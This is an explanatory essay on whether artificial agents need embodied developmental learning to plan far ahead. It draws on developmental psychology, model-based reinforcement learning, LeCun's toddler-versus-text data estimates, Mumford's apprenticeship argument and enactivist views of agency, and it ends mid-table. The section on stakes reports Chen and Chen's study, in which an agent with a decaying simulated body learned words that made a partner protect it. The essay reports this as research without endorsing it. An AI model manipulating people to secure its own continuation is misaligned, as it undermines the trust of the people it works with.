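# Whether long-horizon planning in artificial agents requires embodied developmental learning

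## What planning, agency, embodiment and necessity mean here

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by predicting its results before acting. *Movement Matters! Understanding the Developmental Trajectory of Embodied Planning* (Musculus, Ruggeri and Raab, 2021) reports that children do not match adults on the puzzles psychologists use to test planning until about age fifteen. By then they have learned to crawl, walk and talk, and have had years of trial and error and advice from others. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which parts of that history make long-range planning possible, and whether an artificial agent needs a similar history. They disagree partly about facts and partly about definitions. For example, two researchers who accept the same experimental results can still disagree about whether a simulated robot has a body.

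### Planning as search with a world model

*Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* describes how a driver plans after passing a sign for a roundabout. The driver recalls what the symbols on the sign mean, simulates possible behaviours, judges how each would turn out, and then holds the choice, such as the fifth exit, in memory until the roundabout appears.

This simulation requires a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) distinguish a model from the world itself by the fact that access to a model is reversible. An agent can try an action in the model, return to the starting situation and try another, much as people do in their heads. In the world, it has to continue from the result of its action.

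Write $s$ for a situation, $a$ for an action, $f$ for the world model and $R$ for the reward, a number that scores how well an action in a situation serves the agent's goal. A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead looks for

$$a_1^*,\dots,a_H^* \;=\; \underset{a_1,\dots,a_H}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(\hat{s}_t, a_t)\right], \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} \sim f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

The agent picks the sequence of $H$ actions that would earn the largest total reward, on average, if the world behaved as the model predicts. The hats mark predicted situations, except that $\hat{s}_1$ is the actual current situation. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) uses an objective of this form and points out that the agent can keep its model when the goal changes, because only $R$ changes. The agent also does not have to carry out the whole sequence. In model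 predictive control, it takes the first action, observes the result and plans again.

The planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, an agent takes into account the consequences of its choices. It can exceed $H$. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) adds to the sum a term $V$, an estimate of how well things will go after the last predicted situation. A chess player who looks three moves ahead and then prefers the position with the safer king relies on such an estimate, having learned from earlier games which positions tend to turn out well.

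An agent can also act with foresight without planning. A commuter who always leaves early on rainy days may no longer consider any alternative. Moerland and colleagues distinguish planning from learning by what an algorithm stores. A planning method computes a solution for situations near the present one and often discards it afterwards, while a learning method keeps a solution for all situations, such as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each. Machado teaches a looser definition in a University of Alberta course, where planning is any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. A program that used a model in training and now reacts by rule has planned in Machado's sense, but under the definition at the start of this section it plans only if it still predicts before it acts.

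Psychologists study two kinds of planning in children, mostly with separate tasks. Motor planning is preparing a movement with its end posture or the next movement in mind. In one test that Musculus and colleagues describe, a child inserts a bar into a box, and a child who plans grips it awkwardly, thumb down, so that the hand will be comfortable once the bar has turned over. Cognitive planning is working out a sequence of steps in advance, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Cognitive planning draws on executive function, the group of abilities (working memory, inhibition, flexible switching) that supports goal-directed behaviour. Agency, by contrast, is the capacity to hold a goal and keep adjusting one's actions to reach it when obstacles arise. A toddler who tries one way after another around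 a sofa to reach a ball has agency, but may not have planned any of the steps.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for language models, which is a poor measure of their planning horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The model attempts the task inside a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated calls. A model with a time horizon of four hours may have planned a four-hour task in advance, or it may have taken one short step after another and repaired its mistakes. Nobody can tell which from the time horizon alone.

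### Why looking far ahead is hard

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) notes that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two choices at each step, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 steps and more than a trillion of 40 steps.

Now suppose the planner knows four subgoals, five steps apart, the last of which is the goal itself. Each stretch has 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences, and the planner can search the stretches one at a time, so it has to examine only 4 × 32 = 128 sequences. Knowing where the subgoals are makes the search about 8,000 times smaller.

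People seem to work this way. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone who has rarely gone from work to the post office and heads first for a familiar café, from which the rest of the trip is easy. The route may be a little longer, but it takes less working out. Their theory scores a set of subgoals by the quality of the resulting plans minus the time spent computing them, averaged over all the possible trips in that environment. In an experiment with 806 people and 30 small networks of places, participants' answers fitted this theory better than rival accounts of ideal planning. They fitted even better with a simple rule of thumb, which is to choose places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. A badly chosen subgoal can make a task harder than it would be without one.

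Predictions also become less reliable the further ahead they reach. If a model gets each step right 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent, then a 20-step prediction is right throughout about 82% of the time and a 100-step prediction about 37%. Replanning reduces the effect of these errors because each new observation replaces a prediction, but it helps less with choices the agent cannot undo.

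A long-range planner therefore needs an accurate model, a good sense of which situations are promising, and well-placed subgoals. An agent that learns these from its own successes and failures has to work out which earlier actions caused a later result. This is the problem of credit assignment, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* illustrates it with a dinner. A cook whose guest praises the seasoning knows what to repeat, but one who hears only that the dinner was great can't tell whether the credit belongs to the shopping, the recipe, the sauce or the wine.

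Delay makes this worse. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, most methods of assigning credit rely on recency, according to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). They credit whatever the agent did just before it succeeded, even if a much earlier action was responsible. A standard test is the key-to-door task, in which an agent has to pick up a key early on to open a door later. In *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) had their agents recall specific memories and pass credit directly back to the remembered moments. They liken this to the way people dwell on past actions with satisfaction or regret.

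The cook can make the dinner repeatedly, changing one thing each time, or follow a recipe, in which somebody else has already done the credit assignment. Children ordinarily learn in both ways, but only the first requires the learner to act.

### The parts of embodied developmental learning

Embodiment here means having a physical or simulated body whose movements change what the agent senses next. Other authors define it differently. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) requires a visual, virtual or physical form, which includes a talking avatar but excludes an agent that exists only on the web. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Taken literally, their definition excludes a robot in a simulator, although they refer to virtual embodiment elsewhere in the paper.

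In a related philosophical dispute, some proponents of embodied cognition hold that the body is literally part of the cognitive system. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, that the body only has causal effects on cognition. The question about development is causal and concerns the past. If a woman loses the use of her limbs at forty and still plans as well as before, that is not evidence that she could have learned to plan without them, because she had already had forty years of movement.

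"Embodied developmental learning" bundles together four things that can occur apart:

- a body, in the sense just given;
- interactive experience, which is acting and receiving the consequences, with or without a body (a program that runs commands in a terminal has it);
- a staged order of learning, in which each new skill opens the experience from which the next is learned;
- guidance by other people through language.

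| Learner | Body | Interactive experience | Staged order | Guidance through language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling infant | Yes | Yes | Yes: crawling brings new places and objects within reach | Yes, from the people around it |
| Robot that learns by trial and error | Yes | Yes | Only if its designers arrange one | Only if it can use instructions |
| Game-playing program that learns by playing itself | No | Yes, within the game | In part: as it improves, so does its opponent | No |
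| Video-trained model | No | No: it predicts recordings of what others did | Not usually | Only through speech or captions in the recordings |
| Text-trained model | No | Not from the text; yes if engineers later train it with tools | Not usually | Yes, through what people have written |

Several of these entries could change with a design decision. A company can put a text-trained model into a robot, and a laboratory can train a video model on clips in the order an infant would encounter such scenes. Experimenters can therefore add or remove one ingredient and keep the rest. To isolate the effect of interactive experience, they use a yoked control, a learner that receives the same sensations as an active partner but does not cause them. If the active partner learns more, the sensations alone cannot explain the difference.

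Moerland and colleagues class AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, as a learner with a known model, because its makers gave it the rules and it never had to find out what a move does. It shows that a machine can search far ahead in a world that has already been fully described to it, but an infant gets no such description.

### Three claims about necessity

The human claim is that humans need embodied developmental experience to become long-range planners. The machine claim is that any artificial agent needs such experience to plan far ahead. The weaker, practical claim is that an agent can plan far ahead without such experience, but that having it makes planning more efficient, more robust or more general.

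A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of oxygen, which is necessary for human life. Many bacteria live without oxygen, though, so what is necessary for humans may not be necessary for other systems. Likewise, even if humans need embodied developmental learning to plan over long horizons, it doesn't follow that machines do. Philosophers of mind discuss a parallel possibility called multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces critics' objections to the thesis, but whether or not it is true, inferring a conclusion about machines from a premise about humans requires another premise, for instance that every planner has to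 acquire its world model in the same way.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) comes close to supplying one. It proposes that embodiment is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for generally intelligent agents, partly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This makes the hypothesis worth taking seriously but is only weak evidence for it, since all the agreed examples also consist of living cells, and we can't tell from them which shared feature matters. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, similarly argues that because human intelligence is a sample of one, a test of necessity has to separate what any intelligence would require from what human intelligence happens to exhibit. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accordingly ties human intelligence to the body but does not tie intelligence in general to any particular body.

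The machine claim covers every artificial agent, so a single counterexample refutes it. The counterexample must be a machine that plans in the sense defined above, over a distance that defenders of the claim accept as far, without the experience they call necessary. Whether a machine meets the last condition depends on which ingredients of that experience they have in mind. If a chess program plans far ahead, then a machine planner does not need a body. But the program has played a great many games, so it does not refute the claim that a machine planner needs interactive experience. If a bodiless machine plans badly, that does not show that it needed a body, because it may have had too little memory, training or search time.

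A machine counterexample would not refute the claim about humans, which only a human who became a long-range planner without embodied experience could refute. Nor would the counterexample refute the practical claim, because a machine without a body might have needed a thousand times as much data as one with a body, and only a comparison of the two could show whether it did. Ma and Narayanan hold roughly this combination of views about intelligence in general. They deny that it requires embodiment but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build.

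Inherited experience is knowledge from the lives of embodied people that reaches a machine through the text and recordings it is trained on. It complicates any counterexample trained on human text, because a machine without a body may still have drawn on what people learned with theirs.

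## Theories of how humans come to plan, and the arguments drawn from them for machines

When steering a reward through a maze, four-year-olds think only one level ahead and five-year-olds think two, according to Musculus and colleagues. Researchers explain this progress in four ways. Some think that children plan further as they gain control of their bodies. Others point to brain growth, innate knowledge, or what children learn from other people. A child ordinarily has all four, so each explanation may be partly right. Researchers disagree about which of the four a child could lose and still become a long-range planner, and therefore about which ones a machine would need a substitute for.

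### Planning that starts with movement

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the classic embodied account. He called the period from birth to about age two the sensorimotor stage, and held that infants then think by acting. An infant starts with reflexes such as sucking and grasping, and learns what its actions do by repeating movements that happen to have interesting results. Towards the end of the first year it begins to perform one action for the sake of another, such as pushing a cushion aside to reach a toy. Towards age two it can try out an action in its head.

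Piaget illustrated this last step with his daughter Lucienne, who at sixteen months wanted to get a chain out of a matchbox that was open only a crack. She looked at the slit, opened and closed her mouth several times, then put a finger in the slit and pulled the box open. Piaget thought Lucienne was using her mouth to think about widening the slit, because she did not yet have words for it. If he was right, children become able to imagine actions by performing them, and a child who had never acted would be unable to imagine acting.

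Musculus and colleagues extend this idea to later childhood with the concept of embodied planning. A girl who wants to cross a stream on stepping stones has to know how far she can jump before she can choose a route, and she learns something about the next jump from each landing. In their account, a growing child first has to learn new movements and adjust old ones. This changes her motor planning, which for a while takes up so much attention that her cognitive planning may get worse. Once the new movements are routine, that attention is freed and her cognitive planning improves.

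Support for these predictions is so far indirect. Musculus and colleagues point out that children plan their movements like adults by about age ten, roughly five years before they match adults on planning puzzles. But the earlier skill may not cause the later one, since the brain areas that plan a grip may simply mature sooner. The predicted temporary dip would be better evidence, because brain growth alone could not easily explain why children planned worse just after a growth spurt and recovered with practice.

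*Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (2026) models the earliest part of this story computationally. A newborn mostly reacts. It moves, senses what happened and corrects itself. Over the first months it collects evidence about which movements lead to which sensations, until it can predict a short series of results before it moves. To test the idea, the researchers simulated a learner that steers a dot towards a target with a two-jointed arm it cannot see. The learner can correct its position after each error or carry out a sequence it has predicted in advance. A gate chooses between these based on how wrong the recent predictions were.

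When the gate had only about four steps of history, the learner never learned when to use its predictions. With eight steps, it used prediction when the target allowed some error and went back to reacting when the target required precision. This makes sense because a predicted sequence is useful only while its accumulated errors are small enough for the learner to hit the target.

The simulation shows that experience of moving a body can teach a learner when to look ahead. It does not show planning, and *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* describes the infant's short predictions as less than full planning. The learner's designers also built in the assumptions that the world consists of objects and events and that the learner has a body with connected parts, so even this embodied model starts with some of the knowledge that other theorists credit to evolution.

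### Brain growth as a timetable

The second account is that children plan further ahead as their brains mature. The mathematician and computer vision researcher David Mumford summarises it in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026). Nerve fibres that connect distant parts of the brain need a fatty insulation called myelin to work properly. The brain adds myelin quickly in the first five years and again in adolescence, much of it on the long tracts that link the sensory areas to the frontal lobe. The front of that lobe, the prefrontal cortex, handles planning. As its connections begin to work properly, it can use memories and a picture of the current situation to assemble and compare plans.

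Children's behaviour fits this timetable. Mumford writes that at four or five they begin to remember sequences of events from their own lives and to look forward to future events. They still cannot make a plan that consists of smaller plans, or one with alternatives in case something goes wrong halfway. Those abilities develop fully only in adolescence. If brain growth sets the pace, a four-year-old who practised the Tower of Hanoi every day would get better at it but still not plan like a fifteen-year-old.

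The weakness of this account is that children change in many other ways between five and fifteen, such as going to school and learning more words, and these changes also coincide with the growth of myelin. Practice can stimulate the brain to produce myelin, so the better-connected brain may be partly a result of the child's experience. Mumford himself attributes the slow growth of planning to both new connections and learning from mistakes.

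If the account is right, though, part of what delays planning in children does not apply to machines. A neural network has no fibres that need insulating, and engineers can connect all its parts on the first day. To the extent that brain growth causes the delay, the length of childhood is not evidence of how much experience a planner needs.

### Knowledge that evolution supplied

Piaget thought that infants had to construct even the idea of a lasting object through their own actions. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke disagrees. She and others showed infants events that looked physically impossible, such as one solid object passing through another. Infants a few months old, who can barely reach for things and cannot yet crawl, looked at these events for longer than at ordinary ones. Spelke concludes that humans are born with core knowledge, a small set of systems for representing objects,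 agents and their goals, number, and the shape of space.

On this account, natural selection gives the infant the basic structure of a world model. The infant expects objects to persist and people to pursue goals, so it needs only a few examples to learn how a particular toy or person behaves. Planning then consists of using this model over longer and longer stretches of time. The infant gets some of its examples by moving, but it could also get many of them by watching.

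Core knowledge mostly concerns what happens in the next few seconds, however, so it does not by itself explain how people plan over years, as they do when saving for a house. Some people therefore make the stronger claim that evolution also gave humans instincts for pursuing distant goals. Their reasoning is that one person completes few long-term projects to learn from, whereas natural selection acted on the results of the many that our ancestors completed. On this view, language models struggle with long tasks because they lack those instincts and because their training text records few long projects step by step.

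Evolution can produce behaviour with a long horizon. A young squirrel reared by hand will bury nuts for a winter it has never experienced. But the squirrel isn't planning in the sense used here, because as far as anyone can tell it does not predict the winter and then decide what to do. Its behaviour is more like an evolved rule, which works only as long as the problem stays the same. Humans can also plan for things their ancestors could not have been selected to plan for, such as retirement. At two bits for each of its three billion base pairs, the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is enough for biases in what a child notices and enjoys but hardly enough for detailed plans. It seems more plausible that humans evolved to be good at learning to plan than that they inherited the knowledge of how to do it.

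This account might explain why machines need so much practice. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, notes that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained on more than 160,000 stored games and then on millions of games against versions of itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, would have played at most 50,000. Miller takes such differences as a sign that machines would benefit from continuous sensory data and more control over what they sense. But Lee had an inherited brain and human teachers as well as a body, and we cannot tell from comparing one man with one program which of these let him learn from fewer games.

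### Plans learned from other people

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first do with other people what they later do alone. For example, a mother might tell her son to find the corners of a jigsaw puzzle first. Some months later he says "corners first" aloud to himself as he works, and eventually he only thinks it, which Vygotsky called inner speech. He observed that young children talk about an action during or after it, whereas older children talk before they act, and he thought that speech had by then begun to guide the action. Children also talked to themselves more when something went wrong, such as when they wanted to draw and a pencil was missing.

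Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria tested whether words could control children's movements. He asked children to squeeze a rubber bulb when one light came on and to do nothing when another did. He reported that younger children who told themselves "don't press" often pressed anyway, as if any word were a signal to act. Only at about five or six, he found, did children follow the meaning of the words. Later attempts to reproduce these stages had mixed results, so Luria's ages are less certain than his general idea that children come to control their movements with words.

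Language could extend a child's planning horizon by helping her keep in mind a goal she can't see and by giving her names for the steps along the way. It also lets other people do credit assignment for her. A parent can tell her that the plants died because she forgot to water them last week, which she might never have worked out for herself.

A more radical version of this account centres on credit assignment. Nobody learns by trial and error to pay into a pension, because the reward comes forty years later and only once. The same goes for choosing a career or planting bulbs in autumn. According to this version, people copy such behaviour because they cannot learn it from its results. They pay into pensions because responsible people around them do, and because they get approval for it now. Over many generations, societies have kept the habits that worked and dropped many that didn't, so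 people who follow the surviving habits look as though they had reasoned their way to them. What we call long-range planning would then be a large collection of separate customs, with no general ability behind them.

Much of this is true, but it goes too far, because people can predict a result without having experienced it. Someone who reads on a packet that bulbs planted in October flower in April can combine that fact with the date of her sister's wedding and decide how many to plant, even if nobody she knows has ever done so. She is planning with a world model she got from other people. Correa and colleagues' participants likewise chose sensible subgoals in networks of places where they had no custom to follow. But those were short routes on a screen. It would be harder to show the same for decisions about the next ten years, because copying others and reasoning usually lead to the same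 choice.

Of the four accounts, this one is the most favorable to language models. If long-range planning comes largely from other people's words, a system trained on an enormous number of them has the right material. It may still lack what people learn from each other without writing it down, which is the concern behind Mumford's argument.

### Mumford's twenty years

Humans take about twenty years to become full agents, starting with hand-eye coordination in the first months and ending when the whole prefrontal cortex is in use. Companies now want AI systems to act on their own in offices and hospitals, but Mumford thinks these systems will fail unless they go through a similar development. He proposes a design in which one central language model serves several agents, each learning to work in its own surroundings.

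Mumford's list starts with the body, but most of his argument is about other people. He compares office work to the stage at which children learn to play together, and writes that an artificial assistant should begin as an apprentice, learning its colleagues' jobs and personalities and remembering its own mistakes. As a warning, he describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of solid tungsten. Claude concluded that many employees would want one, ordered a supply and ran out of money when nobody bought them. A body probably would not have helped. Claude needed a better understanding of engineers' humor, or at least a habit of checking demand before ordering. The argument for apprenticeship therefore supports giving a program interactive experience and guidance from people, both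 of which it can have without a body.

The figure of twenty years also includes the time the brain takes to grow, which Mumford describes in detail but does not subtract. Many copies of a machine can also run at once and combine what they learn, which children cannot do. Mumford could fairly reply that social experience is hard to speed up. If a tactless email damages a working relationship, the consequences may take weeks to appear, however fast the assistant writes. This is a good reason to expect machines to learn some lessons slowly, but it does not show that they would need twenty years.

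Mumford also doubts that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the right tool for choosing a sequence of actions. He suggests that the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), designed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, may do better. In the version he describes, an encoder turns each image into a short description, and a predictor uses that description and an action to predict the next description. To plan, the system looks for actions whose predicted result matches the description of its goal. This is a world model much like those in the previous section. Mumford's doubt makes more sense if it applies only to systems that learn just to continue a text, because JEPA's encoder and predictor are themselves neural networks, which makes JEPA a kind of deep learning. Mumford also accepts that machines have mastered games by playing against themselves. AlphaZero did so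 with a deep network that guided its search.

### LeCun's comparison between a toddler and a text corpus

LeCun argues that no system will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone, and he supports this with a calculation. He won the Turing Award and spent twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta before leaving to found AMI, a company that builds world models.

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) estimates that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years. He assumes that the optic nerves have two million fibres, each of which carries about ten bytes a second. The child's eyes therefore deliver

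$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes.}$$

LeCun compares this with a language model trained on ten trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. At two bytes per token, that is $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. The child has received about 58 times as much data, which he rounds to 50, and passes the model's total after fewer than 300 waking hours, or about a month.

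In a later interview, reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries two megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure. He also assumes more text and more bytes per token than before.

| | 2024 slides | Later interview |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text corpus | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Size of the corpus | 20 terabytes | 60 terabytes |
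| Flow through the optic nerves | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Child's visual input by age four | 1,152 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Ratio of child to corpus | 58 | 1.9 |

LeCun also considers a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, which would reduce the ratio of the child's data to the text's to 1.3, and he now describes the two quantities as about equal, at roughly 100 terabytes each. On the new figures, the child's data exceeds the text's from about age two. These figures may still overstate how much the child receives. Other estimates put the optic nerve's data rate at between one and ten megabits a second, which gives between 7 and 72 terabytes by age four. The child's advantage, originally put at fiftyfold, now depends on which estimate is used.

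The number of bytes a person receives is a poor measure of what they learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives several gigabytes, even on the lower estimate, and learns very little. A message that the bridge is closed takes only a few dozen bytes and can change the whole day's plans. LeCun could answer that repetitive data are useful because they let a learner discover what stays the same as other things change. That may be true, but it is an argument about the kind of data, and the total would then matter much less. A child born blind receives none of these visual bytes, so if the total mattered most, we would expect blindness to severely impair planning.

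LeCun's recent work puts more weight on the kind of data a model learns from. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, reports a study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other researchers confirm this, it will be a stronger argument than the toddler calculation, although a planner needs more than a good picture of the world.

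*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Even if he is right that text is not enough, it does not follow that a machine needs a body. A machine can watch recordings, and LeCun's own slides equate the child's 16,000 hours with half an hour of uploads to YouTube. Counting visual input also leaves out everything the child does. A yoked control, who does not act, would receive exactly as many bytes as the partner who does. LeCun's argument therefore favours training on video, but it does not distinguish between a child who explores a kitchen and one who sees the same kitchen on a screen.

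He also gives examples that have more to do with action, writing that any house cat can plan complex actions and any seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in twenty hours. The cat is evidence against the view that all planning depends on language, although it plans only short actions, such as a jump onto a wardrobe. The young driver is less informative because he already has seventeen years of experience of moving, an almost mature brain and an instructor in the next seat, so each of the four accounts can explain how quickly he learns.

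The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but questions his remedy. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he argues that a world model has to contain explicit knowledge about time, space, causes, people and objects that a system can look up and reason with. He regards JEPA as one more opaque neural network that lacks this structure. LeCun and Marcus can agree that a planner needs a world model and still disagree about how much of it has to be built in rather than learned from raw observation. The same question divides Spelke from those who think that infants learn nearly everything.

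### Whether an agent needs something to lose

Enactivist philosophers think these arguments about data overlook a more basic requirement, which is that an agent must have something at stake. They hold that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. Unlike a person, who may go hungry after planning badly, a language model loses nothing when its plans fail.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets out three conditions for agency. An agent has to produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its goals have to come from its own need to continue. And it has to be the source of its actions, meaning that it regulates its exchanges with the world according to those goals. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds the membrane and the chemistry that keep it alive, this makes sugar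 good for it and poison bad, and it moves accordingly. Human goals need not be so closely tied to survival. A person also maintains a network of habits and an identity, and a philosopher may struggle over a paper because she sees herself as a philosopher. A language model, they argue, fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. People build and maintain it, its goals come from its training and its users, and it mostly acts when somebody prompts it.

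Barandiaran and Almendros also describe the opposing view, functionalism, which they reject. Functionalists define a mental process by the part it plays between input and output. If you read in the newspaper that it will rain and take an umbrella, it makes no difference to them that you never saw the clouds. On this view, a model that draws the same conclusion from the same text has reasoned in the same way, whether or not it has a body.

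However that dispute is resolved, the enactive argument does not show that long-horizon planning in machines requires embodied developmental learning. Its notion of agency is more demanding than the one used here, which does not depend on where the goal comes from. Agency in the demanding sense is also neither sufficient nor necessary for planning. The bacterium has it but does not plan. AlphaZero plans, since it considers sequences of moves before choosing one, but it is not an agent in that sense because losing a game does it no harm. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves treat it as an open empirical question whether language models can at least perform as if they were agents.

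A more modest version of the argument is that an agent with something to lose will learn better. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models have no real concern for the truth, and that agents which have to protect their own continued existence would learn why truth matters. However, they define embodiment so broadly that it includes an internet router which learns from its traffic. An agent that works through a terminal and learns from the results would seem to qualify too, so their argument is really for interactive experience.

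If stakes do help, engineers can try to supply them. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built an artificial agent with a simulated body whose health declines and does not reset between encounters. The agent learned which ways of speaking made a partner more willing to protect it, and chose its words based on how the partner's response would affect its remaining life. When the researchers reset the body each time, the agent's words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long the agent could go on. Chen and Chen also list six earlier systems that they think have similar stakes, including one in which language-model agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently at zero.

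An enactivist can object that in all these systems a programmer decided that low health was bad, and that because the agent did not make itself, its need to survive is not its own. This position is consistent, but it concerns where the agent's goals came from and gives no reason to expect an agent with goals chosen by someone else to plan less far ahead. A planner needs some way to score outcomes, which $R$ provides in the formula given earlier, and the formula works the same way whoever chose the score.

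Miller reaches a conclusion close to the enactive one for different reasons. She argues that agency requires a sense of embodiment because an agent has to sense and change the world outside it. She allows that a system can be an agent within a limited world, such as a simple game, but says that its agency is then limited too. This is reasonable as a point about breadth, but it does not apply to the planning horizon, because looking far ahead can help even in a very narrow world such as chess.

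### What each account predicts

The four accounts are easiest to tell apart in children who lack one of the usual advantages. Studying children who cannot move tests the embodied account, and studying children without early language tests the social one, though both tests are imperfect. A child with paralysed limbs may still direct her gaze, and if she can speak she can ask someone to bring her a toy, so she still acts and sees the results. Defenders of the embodied account have to say in advance whether this is enough for her to learn to plan. Many conditions that prevent movement also damage the brain, so poor planning in children with those conditions would fit the maturation account as well.

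The maturation and evolved-priors accounts predict much the same for both children, so these cases are not evidence for one over the other. The predictions for machines follow less directly from the accounts, because none was originally about machines and each needs an extra assumption to apply to them.

| Account | Child who cannot move | Child without early language | Machine without a body |
|---|---|---|---|
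| Embodied | Plans poorly, even with normal language, unless gaze, speech or a powered wheelchair provides enough other ways to act | Plans roughly normally, at least in practical tasks | Plans poorly, except where text or recordings pass on what people learned with their bodies |
| Maturation | Plans normally and on time if the brain is healthy | Plans normally and on time | May plan well from the start, if its designers give it the right connections |
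| Evolved priors | Plans almost normally | Plans almost normally | Plans poorly until designers build in the missing knowledge or very large amounts of training replace it |
| Social and linguistic | Plans normally if other people talk with the child and include it in what they do | Reaches nearby goals but has trouble with distant ones | Plans well where people have written down how to do something, and worse where they learn it by working together |

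## Observational studies of movement skill and planning in children

If children learn to plan by moving, a child who moves skilfully should usually plan better than a clumsier child of the same age. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in babies, schoolchildren and adults, with conflicting results. One difficulty is that a one-year-old and a fifteen-year-old plan such different things that researchers have to test them with different tasks.

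### How far ahead children plan at each age

The psychologist Peter Willatts studied the two-step actions that Piaget described in babies towards the end of their first year. He put a toy out of reach on the far end of a cloth. A baby who pulls the cloth and picks up the toy may have planned both actions, but some babies just like pulling cloths. If babies pull the cloth less when there is no toy on it, they are probably pulling it to get the toy.

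To plan further ahead, a child has to remember a goal she cannot see. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, a review of research on infants, reports that twelve-month-olds can wait up to ten seconds before searching for a hidden toy. By eighteen months, they look in the correct hiding place out of four about 75% of the time.

During the preschool years, children also start to prepare for later needs. In tests like Thomas Suddendorf's, a child sees a problem in one room, such as a box that needs a key. The child then plays somewhere else before choosing one of several objects to take back. Cristina Atance asks children what they would take on an imagined trip, for example to somewhere cold.

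In a maze task from Christoph Völter and Josep Call, children move a reward down one level at a time, and a turn that looks fine at one level can lead to a trap further down. Four-year-olds think one level ahead, and five-year-olds think two levels ahead.

Motor planning improves over a longer period. In *No Interrelation of Motor Planning and Executive Functions across Young Ages*, Wunsch, Pfister and colleagues (2016) tested 189 children aged three to ten and 28 adults. One of their tests was the bar-transport task, which tests whether a child will grip a bar awkwardly in order to finish comfortably. The experimenter names the end to put in a hole, and for one end an ordinary overhand grip leaves the hand twisted. Children passed if they chose an underhand grip for that end in at least two of three attempts.

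Only 24% of three-year-olds passed. A child who chose grips at random would pass half the time, so most three-year-olds were probably using the overhand grip out of habit. The pass rate rose to 62% at age five, hardly changed until eight, and reached 95% at ten, about the same as the adult rate.

The age at which children plan like adults depends on the movement. In the grasp-height task, participants moved a toilet plunger from a middle shelf to a higher or lower one. To put it on the high shelf without stretching, a person has to grip it near the bottom. For moves to the high shelf, 93% of adults adjusted their grip this way, but only 45% of ten-year-olds did.

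Cognitive planning takes even longer to develop. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to rebuild a tower of discs on another peg, moving one disc at a time. A natural subgoal is to move all the smaller discs to the spare peg, because the largest disc can't move until they are out of the way. After moving the largest disc, the player has to move the smaller ones again to put them on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so a full tower of three discs takes 7 moves, four discs take 15 and five take 31.

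Wunsch and colleagues gave everyone aged seven or over the same set of tower problems, which took 7 to 31 moves to solve. They counted a problem as unsolved if someone used more than twice the necessary moves or did nothing for 90 seconds. Seven-year-olds solved 42% of the problems, ten-year-olds 57% and adults 66%. This fits Musculus and colleagues' finding that children catch up with adults on such puzzles at about fifteen.

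| Age | Task | What children can do | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the first year | Toy on a cloth | Pull the cloth to get the toy | One action |
| 3 to 5 | Choosing an object for later | Pick what they will need | Usually minutes, or an imagined trip |
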